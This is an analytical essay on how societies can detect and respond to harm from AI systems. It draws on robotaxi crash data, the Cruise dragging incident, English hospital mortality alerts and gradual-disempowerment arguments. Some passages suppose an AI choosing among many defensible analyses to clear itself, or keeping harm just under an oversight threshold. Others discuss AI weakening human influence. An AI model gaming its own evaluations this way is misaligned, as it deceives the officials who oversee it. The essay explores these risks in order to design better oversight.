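In January, before the IIHS study came out, Zipper (2026) answered the title question of *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* with "We Don't Know", which is still the right answer for deaths. Quartz mentions analysts' concern that Waymo drives only on city roads it has already mapped. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that because the software keeps changing, many of the miles were driven by versions no longer on the road. Waymo pools all its versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each. Teoh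 and colleagues add that the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a fleet can beat it and still do worse than a sober, attentive driver.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims are useful evidence because the claimant wants money and the insurer would rather not pay. An operator that played down a crash would still have to deal with the other driver's lawyer.

The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims from 25.3 million driverless miles with Swiss Re's records of human drivers, which cover more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. Electrek's *Study Waymo's robotaxi provides higher safety performance than human drivers* (2024) reports 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Waymo's cars had nine property damage claims, while human drivers would have had about 75 over the same distance. Because nine is a small count, the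 true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 95%. Compared with human drivers in recent car models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so newer hardware explains little of the difference.

Crash counts and liability claims have different weaknesses. Waymo's crash figures include every collision, regardless of who caused it, and nearly half of its injury crashes are rear-end collisions, usually with the Waymo in front. Liability claims mostly exclude these, so they come closer to measuring how well the cars drive. But an operator could reduce its claims by paying small sums privately, and injury claims may take years to settle.

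These studies are less independent than they look. Swiss Re had its own data on human drivers and IIHS used state police records, but both took the driverless mileage from Waymo, because no federal rule requires any company to publish it. Inflated mileage would make both the crash rate and the claims rate look better. But Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage threefold to account for all of IIHS's result, which would be hard to reconcile with the trips it reports to California's regulator. A 10% overstatement would be much harder to notice, but correcting it would only raise IIHS's ratio from 0.32 to 0.35.

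### Crash reports written by the company

Most of what the public knows about these crashes comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. The order applies if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Without that window, a crash would count as the human driver's if the software handed back control a moment before the collision.

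At first, companies using fully self-driving cars had to report any physical contact. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 introduced a minimum level of property damage, closer to the one for police reports. Teoh and colleagues welcomed the change because it spares researchers from reading hundreds of reports about scratches, but it also made figures from before and after the amendment less comparable. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents involving injury or property damage fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. Some of that fall may come from the new threshold. US statisticians published counts under both the old and new rules when the classification of deaths changed, but nobody did so for these crashes. The amended form also dropped the postcode of each crash, which researchers need to match crashes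 to local benchmarks, though NHTSA restored it in September 2025.

The order depends on companies reporting on time. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because its crash reports had often arrived several months after the crash. The order allowed one or five days from when the company learned of it. The order also covers driver-assistance systems, which most Teslas rely on and which leave a person responsible for the driving. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the fault. NHTSA could see the delay because every report gives the date of the crash. If a company never files a report, NHTSA has to learn of the crash from another source, such as a police record, a complaint or a news story.

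A report filed on time can still be slanted. Companies write the crash descriptions, and Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all of them had passages blacked out, some from start to finish. Jang used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sort the reports by type of crash and identify which vehicle had struck the other. According to the form's separate record of where the vehicles touched, the self-driving car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes. The model reached the same answer in only seven of these, even though it was told to use only the points of contact. Jang concluded that the model's answers reflected the companies' framing, and used the form's fixed fields for the main analysis.

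The descriptions also leave things out. Among 112 crashes in which an airbag went off, the model classed 20 as too minor to report to the police. In all 20, the fixed fields recorded the airbag but the description didn't mention it. So a regulator would get a milder picture from an AI summary of the descriptions than from counting the fixed fields, even if no company had written anything false.

Fixed fields can mislead as well. In 791 crashes only the self-driving car needed towing, while in 159 only the other vehicle did. Jang points out that operators tow any car that can't drive itself away, and the only problem may be a broken sensor, so a tow doesn't necessarily mean heavy damage.

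### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The car braked but ran into her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had meant to inform regulators by playing the whole video in their meetings, but that poor internet connections sometimes disrupted it and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written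 reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. A paper from the California State Assembly confirms that Cruise lost its permits both for carrying the public and for testing without a driver. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country, and its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 to settle a criminal case, in which it admitted filing a false report. Those payments were small compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxis that December.

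Cruise would not have stood out in crash statistics. IIHS judged that Cruise's car was or may have been mainly responsible for 22% of its 41 reportable driverless crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo, a small difference given so few crashes. Nobody could calculate a crash rate per mile, because Cruise had not published its mileage.

The only detailed record of the dragging was on Cruise's own cameras. The dragging came to light because Cruise had told more than one agency about the crash, and the agencies compared what they knew. With one regulator and one meeting, Cruise's incomplete account might have gone uncorrected for much longer. Regulators would depend less on the company's candour if operators had to send them the raw recording automatically after any injury, though an operator could still tamper with it.

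### Off the freeway without a collision

California's latest intervention against Waymo followed incidents that, according to Sataua, caused no collisions or injuries. On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and barred it. Sataua reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere.

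Waymo could cite 82% fewer injury crashes, but that figure covers only ordinary streets, so it is weak evidence about freeway roadworks. Even a freeway average might have hidden the problem, because cars seldom meet a closed lane and road workers, like the patients of a closed clinic, are a small group in a large total. The DMV acted on a specific, repeated failure that people had witnessed.

It was also the second attempt. Similar incidents had led to restrictions in May, and Waymo made changes before gradually resuming freeway rides from late July. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 incidents in closed freeway work zones, which led to a recall of about 4,000 cars, the fleet's sixth. The regulator could test whether the repair had worked by watching how the cars handled the next lane closure.

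The DMV let Waymo keep driving on ordinary streets. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that allow the agency to restrict a permit as well as suspend one. A regulator can restrict a permit earlier and on weaker evidence than it would need for a suspension, because a mistake does less harm.

### Which of these conditions other AI systems lack

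Self-driving cars are easier to judge by their outcomes than many other uses of AI. When a car hits someone, it happens in public, in a known place, and the company operating it is easy to identify. The harm is immediate, so nearly all of the delay comes from reporting the crash and deciding how to respond. Human drivers in the same city provide a comparison, and the victim has a lawyer to pursue a claim.

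| | Driverless taxi | AI that gives medical advice | AI that persuades voters or runs a region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do outsiders notice the harm? | Usually at once | Sometimes, weeks or years later | Often not, or they blame something else |
| Can they trace it to the system? | Yes | Only if someone kept the conversation | Rarely |
| Is there a comparison group? | Human drivers nearby | Patients who didn't use it, who may differ in other ways | Perhaps none |
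| Can a victim claim money? | Yes | Yes, but the cause is hard to prove | Seldom, since having been persuaded is not an injury in law |
| Can someone stop it? | A state can withdraw a permit | A health regulator may have the power | Only people who may rely on it for information |

A government could fill some of these gaps by requiring the developer of a medical chatbot to publish how many people consult it, just as IIHS wants every robotaxi company to publish its mileage. It could also require incident reports with fixed fields and let patients send a copy of a conversation directly to an inspector. Someone other than the developer would then have a record of the advice, and malpractice insurers could price the risk.

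A robotaxi has almost no influence over the people who judge it, and that condition is harder to reproduce. It can't persuade an injured pedestrian that she is unhurt, and it doesn't write the police report or advise the DMV. The AI that read the crash reports in Jang's study leaned towards the companies' version even though it had no stake in them. Officials who rely on an AI for information about its own work would need at least one account of each serious failure that hadn't passed through that AI, like the one the DMV got from another agency about the dragging.

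## From a bad reading to a change of course

California's regulator could bar Waymo from freeways because it knew whose cars had driven into the construction zone and had the legal power to restrict the company's permit. When a national death count rises, officials rarely know who is responsible or have the legal power to restrict them. If deaths rise by 4% in the year after an AI takes over most public services, officials may have an accurate figure on time and still not know whether the AI caused the increase. They may also disagree about what the figure means, or have little reason to act on it.

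### Comparing early and late adopters

Deaths could have risen because the winter was hard or the population was ageing. If every region adopted the AI on the same day, no region can show what would have happened without it. The invented figures below describe a country that introduced the AI in two stages.

| Deaths per 10,000 people | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopters (AI from January 2028) | 100 | 108 | 116 |
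| Late adopters (AI from January 2029) | 90 | 94 | 102 |

In 2028 the early adopters had 14 more deaths per 10,000 people than the late adopters, but a gap of 10 existed before the AI arrived. The early adopters' own rate rose by 8, but the late adopters' rate rose by 4 without any AI. A difference-in-differences estimate deals with both problems by subtracting one rise from the other:

(108 − 100) − (94 − 90) = 4.

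The AI therefore caused 4 extra deaths per 10,000 people, assuming the early adopters' rate would also have risen by 4 without it. Analysts call this assumption parallel trends. They can check whether the two groups' death rates changed by the same amount before 2028, but *Fused Extended Two-Way Fixed Effects for Difference-in-Differences With Staggered Adoptions* (2023) notes that this doesn't guarantee the rates would have kept doing so without the AI.

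The assumption is especially doubtful if officials send the AI first to regions that have just had a terrible year. Deaths there would probably have fallen anyway, which makes the AI look better than it is. *When Do Outcome Driven Treatments Break Parallel Trends?* (2022) identifies this return towards normal as one of two ways the assumption fails when past results influence who adopts. Choosing the early regions by lottery avoids the problem.

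By 2029 the late adopters also have the AI, so no untreated group is left for comparison. Both groups' rates rose by 8 that year, so an analyst who subtracts one from the other gets zero. The invented figures assume a background rise of 4 a year, plus 4 deaths from the AI in its first year and 8 in its second. Deaths from the AI therefore rose from 4 to 8 among early adopters and from 0 to 4 among late ones, and the two increases cancel out. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) leaves out groups that already have the treatment, because they are not a useful comparison without further assumptions. According to *Treatment Effects in Staggered Adoption Designs with Non-Parallel Trends* (2023), once every region has the AI, no method that relies on a comparison group can recover its effects from then on.

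### The price of staying AI-free

A government could keep a comparison group by leaving some regions without the AI for longer. In a country of 50 million people with 100 deaths per 10,000 a year, an AI that prevents or causes 2 deaths per 10,000 changes the death rate by 2%. Detecting that change takes about (3/0.02)² = 22,500 expected deaths in the AI-free regions.

| Share of people kept AI-free | Time to detect the change | Deaths in AI-free regions that a good AI would have prevented | Deaths elsewhere that a bad AI would have caused |
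|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5 years | 450 | About 45,000 |
| 10% | 5.4 months | 450 | About 4,000 |

Using the larger group doesn't increase the total benefits missed, because the test ends sooner, and it greatly limits the damage if the AI is harmful. A real test would take longer than this, since a flu outbreak can raise deaths across a whole region. Many small AI-free districts would therefore be better than one large one. Residents who wait years could fairly ask why they should go without a better doctor for everyone else's benefit.

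AI-free districts are also never completely free of AI, because their residents read the same national news and some travel to hospitals elsewhere. If AI-written health advice in national newspapers raises the death rate everywhere by 3 per 10,000, the subtraction removes those deaths from the estimate.

Keeping one service, such as emergency care, human-run throughout the country provides a weaker comparison, because deaths in emergency departments and clinics can change for different reasons. But it would keep some staff in practice at working without the AI.

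### Asking an AI why deaths rose

Officials who see the rise may ask an AI to explain it. Even an honest analyst has to make choices, such as which baseline to use and whether to leave out an unusual heatwave.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems independently tested the same hypothesis on the same data. Their results varied widely, and changing the model or the persona in its instructions shifted them systematically. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that 86% of the analyses passed an independent AI review for mistakes, and that the shift remained among those that passed. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents told to hold opposing beliefs often reported opposing conclusions from the same data, including in public health. Human researchers who favoured immigration and those who opposed it have also drawn opposite conclusions from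 the same data about how immigration affects support for the welfare state.

To protect its record, an AI could therefore run a thousand defensible analyses and present one that cleared it. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), which tested six models on a single task, recommends running the analysis many times and using models from at least two providers. Officials could also ask one team to make the case against the AI and another to defend it, then publish every analysis either team ran. But it is safer to choose the method before anyone sees the figures.

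### Thresholds and false alarms

Officials can choose the response in advance too. A law might require the government to stop expanding the AI and appoint an outside investigator if deaths exceed those in the AI-free districts by 3% for six months. Legislators would agree to this before knowing whom it would embarrass, and the AI could not talk officials out of it afterwards. However, a local outbreak could trigger the rule even if the AI had done nothing wrong, and an AI that knew the rule could keep the excess at 2.9%. A rule about deaths also would not address harms legislators did not foresee.

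Setting the threshold involves a trade-off. Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 services, ten of which are harming people.

| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful services that set off an alarm | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Harmless services that set off an alarm | 99 of 990 | 1 of 990 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 8% | 83% |

With enough investigators, the sensitive threshold is better because they will find nine harmful services. But if they start ignoring nine alarms out of ten because of false alarms, they will find only about one. With the strict threshold, they might follow up every alarm and find five.

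*Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* explains that the designers of England's hospital mortality alerts chose a strict threshold because too many false alarms would erode confidence in the system. They set the yearly chance of a false alarm at 0.1% for each chart, which still allows about 16 false alarms a year across all the charts. Chance alone could account for 49 of the 255 alerts between January 2011 and November 2013.

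Case-by-case judgement lets officials take account of an outbreak or notice a harm that no rule mentions. But a bad figure nearly always has a possible innocent explanation, and officials who approved the AI have a reason to accept it.

A government could combine automatic steps with human judgment. Crossing the threshold would trigger only steps that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as an outside inquiry and a pause in expanding the AI's use. People would decide whether to withdraw the AI, since switching off a system that runs hospitals could kill patients. Anyone who wanted to cancel the automatic steps would have to publish their reasons.

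### What English hospitals did after an alert

When deaths for a diagnosis or procedure cross the threshold, researchers at Imperial College London send an alert letter to the hospital trust and inform the Care Quality Commission, which regulates English hospitals. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) examined the regulator's records on 204 alerts from 2011 to 2013. The regulator had asked for an investigation in 154 of them. Across all alerts since 2007, the letter typically went out 15 weeks after deaths crossed the threshold.

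| Result | Share of the 154 cases |
|---|---|
| The trust reported a review of patients' notes | 90% |
| The trust found care that it could improve | 69% |
| The trust thought failings might have affected patients' outcomes | 25% |
| The trust produced an action plan that the regulator accepted | 77% |

These figures don't show that the alerts identified the worst hospitals, because reviewers who know about an alert are looking for problems and might find some anywhere. Cecil and colleagues also could not establish whether trusts carried out their plans. The regulator pursued only 11 of 25 alerts (44%) when the trust had received one for the same condition within the past year, compared with 79% of the others, even though a second alert should usually be more worrying than the first.

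*Evaluation of a national surveillance system for mortality alerts* (Aylin, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) combined statistics with a survey of 78 trusts and interviews with 73 people at 11 of them. The regulator told the researchers that trusts often tried at first to dismiss an alert as invalid, and that it had to press them to investigate. At one trust, staff blamed high mortality on the poverty and poor health of the local population.

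All 11 trusts eventually reviewed patients' notes. Part of the response was better record-keeping, but trusts also changed how they treated patients. Many arranged for a cardiologist to see people with suspected heart attacks sooner, and one consultant stocked a trolley with everything needed to treat sepsis quickly. Several managers had already been trying to reduce deaths and used the letter to win over reluctant colleagues, so an alert can be useful even when a hospital already knows about the problem.

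Aylin and colleagues estimated that the risk of death, relative to the risk expected for the hospital's mix of patients, fell by 58% within nine months of an alert. The later journal paper, which covered 172 alerts, put the fall at 61%.

| Period | Observed deaths | Expected deaths | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months ending with the alert | 3.77 | 1.99 | 1.89 |
| First three months afterwards | 2.49 | 1.93 | 1.29 |
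| Months 4 to 6 | 2.21 | 1.81 | 1.22 |
| Months 10 to 12 | 2.20 | 1.93 | 1.14 |

Most of the fall in deaths came in the first three months, before the letters normally went out. Some hospitals were watching their own figures and may have acted early, as staff described in interviews. But an alert comes at the end of a run of high counts, which usually includes some bad luck even when the hospital has a real problem. Deaths tend to fall when the bad luck ends, whatever the hospital does. Aylin and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely because the charts respond only to sustained increases. The journal paper, by many of the same researchers, could not rule it out. The timing of the fall supports the more cautious view.

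Changes in coding explain little. After alerts for heart attacks and sepsis, recoding raised the relative risk by 1–5%, so it can't have caused the fall.

The researchers had no suitable comparison group, because hospitals with alerts differ from those without in their death rates, the outcome being studied. Imperial withheld 52 alerts, but these did not provide a suitable comparison either, because it withheld them for involving few expected deaths or repeating a recent alert. The regulator already chose not to pursue a quarter of the 204 alerts. If it chose by lottery which borderline alerts to pursue, it could find out whether pursuing them saves lives.

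An AI developer could benefit from the same uncertainty. If it releases an update after an unusually bad quarter, deaths will probably fall in the next quarter even if the update did nothing, and the developer can take credit for the drop.

### When a government no longer needs its citizens

English hospitals responded partly because a regulator pressed them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could weaken this sort of pressure throughout society without any system seizing power. People influence institutions openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also because economies and states need their work. In the United States, for example, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century. If AI does most of that work, institutions will have less reason to look after people.

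Suppose that closing a region's clinics leaves 5% of its workers too ill to work. If wage taxes bring in 80 million a year, the region loses 4 million in revenue, so clinics that cost 2 million pay for themselves. If AI profits have replaced most of that revenue and wage taxes bring in only 10 million, the region loses 0.5 million. The death count is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second the treasury saves money by ignoring it.

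*Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI use, compares such governments to states that are funded by oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. The comparison is useful but inexact, because several oil states, including Saudi Arabia, spend heavily on public services.

Kulveit and colleagues think people would struggle to resist because losses of influence in one area spread to others. For instance, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that the loss of influence could begin before AI replaces anyone, if people working with AI assistants produce work that departs from human values and still outcompete people working alone.

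In the milder version of the scenario, people keep their wealth and may even grow richer while their influence declines. Hard indicators could look good throughout. If deaths later started to rise, people might no longer have the power to do anything about it.

Officials can also keep the legal power to stop an AI but lose the practical ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that disabling a system can cause serious disruption once hospitals or banks depend on it. Independent backup systems, people who still have the necessary skills, and a rehearsed switchover procedure reduce the disruption. Staff from AI-free districts could help, because they would still know how to run a hospital without the AI.

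Institutions also serve people they don't depend on economically. Rich democracies spend a great deal on pensioners, most of whom no longer work but who vote and have children who care about them. This is evidence against the strongest form of the argument, although pensioners' votes protect them only while elections still decide who governs.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for treating people as onlookers and assuming that feedback only makes matters worse. Real societies also push back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on AI. The threatened workers are now often skilled professionals, who may organise more effectively. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, Europe and China because their institutions differ. Analysts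 could then compare countries, which would help with attribution.

Jedlička accepts that disempowerment could still happen, and perhaps continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it, and that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power. The critique gives reason to think a smooth worldwide decline is less likely, but little reason to expect resistance to succeed. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and a strike loses much of its force if AI can do the strikers' work. People also have to discover a harm before they can organise against it.

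### Evidence that a small group can use

Even a government that responds well to most voters could fail to help the villagers who lost their clinics, because most voters are doing well. The villagers need to be able to find the harm themselves and force someone to investigate.

Imperial holds back alerts that involve fewer than five expected deaths. This avoids many false alarms but can miss a rise in deaths across several small places. If four deaths are expected in each of six villages and 40 people die in total, no village would qualify for an alert on its own. Together they have 16 more deaths than the 24 expected, over three times the typical chance variation of √24 ≈ 4.9. To show that they haven't just picked the six worst villages, the residents should define the group by a shared event, such as every village that lost a clinic in 2027.

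They can do this only if the data include the date of each closure, the distance to the nearest remaining clinic and the version of the AI that made the decision. Breakdowns by age, sex, ethnicity and income matter too. English hospital records already include ethnicity and a measure of neighbourhood poverty.

Statistical adjustment can hide harm to a minority. Imperial's model uses poverty to calculate expected deaths. Suppose 10% of poor patients with some illness would die with good care, but hospitals everywhere treat them badly and 12% die. The model will then predict 12%, so every hospital will look normal. Without the adjustment, hospitals in poor areas would look bad because their patients arrive in worse health. Publishing results with and without the adjustment would let outsiders see how much difference it makes.

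A law could require an outside body to investigate if, say, 200 residents signed a petition or deaths in a group passed a set threshold. The residents would not need majority support or the AI operator's consent. The body would need a deadline and its own staff, and the residents would need money for an expert of their choice. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that rights to contest decisions become useless once institutions can no longer handle challenges, though only a simulation supports this claim. One reassuring answer should not settle the matter, because the English regulator often did not pursue repeat alerts.

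Investigators should work from doctors' original notes, complaints as people wrote them and the AI's own logs. Someone the AI's operator does not control should hold copies. In a small village, a record can identify a person even without a name. An independent statistician could therefore analyse the records in a secure room and publish only the results, and families could still release their relatives' records.

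The people who read the notes can be biased too. Aylin and colleagues cite a study of 1,000 deaths in which reviewers may have overlooked poor care of the frailest patients. Mixing the villagers' notes with others, without telling reviewers which are which, would at least stop them from judging the villagers by a different standard.

An inquiry might lead the government to send a mobile clinic, and deaths might then return to normal. The villagers could still object that nobody consulted them, or that an elderly man now has to undress in front of a camera instead of a nurse he has known for 20 years. Officials can count public hearings, successful appeals and the days it takes to reach a human official. But an AI could hold many hearings and ignore them all, or grant appeals only on trivial matters.

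Hard indicators don't record whether people have a real say or feel respected. Investigators have to ask, and people's answers depend partly on what the AI has taught them to expect. Unedited interviews from before the clinics closed would at least let later residents see what people in their villages used to expect.
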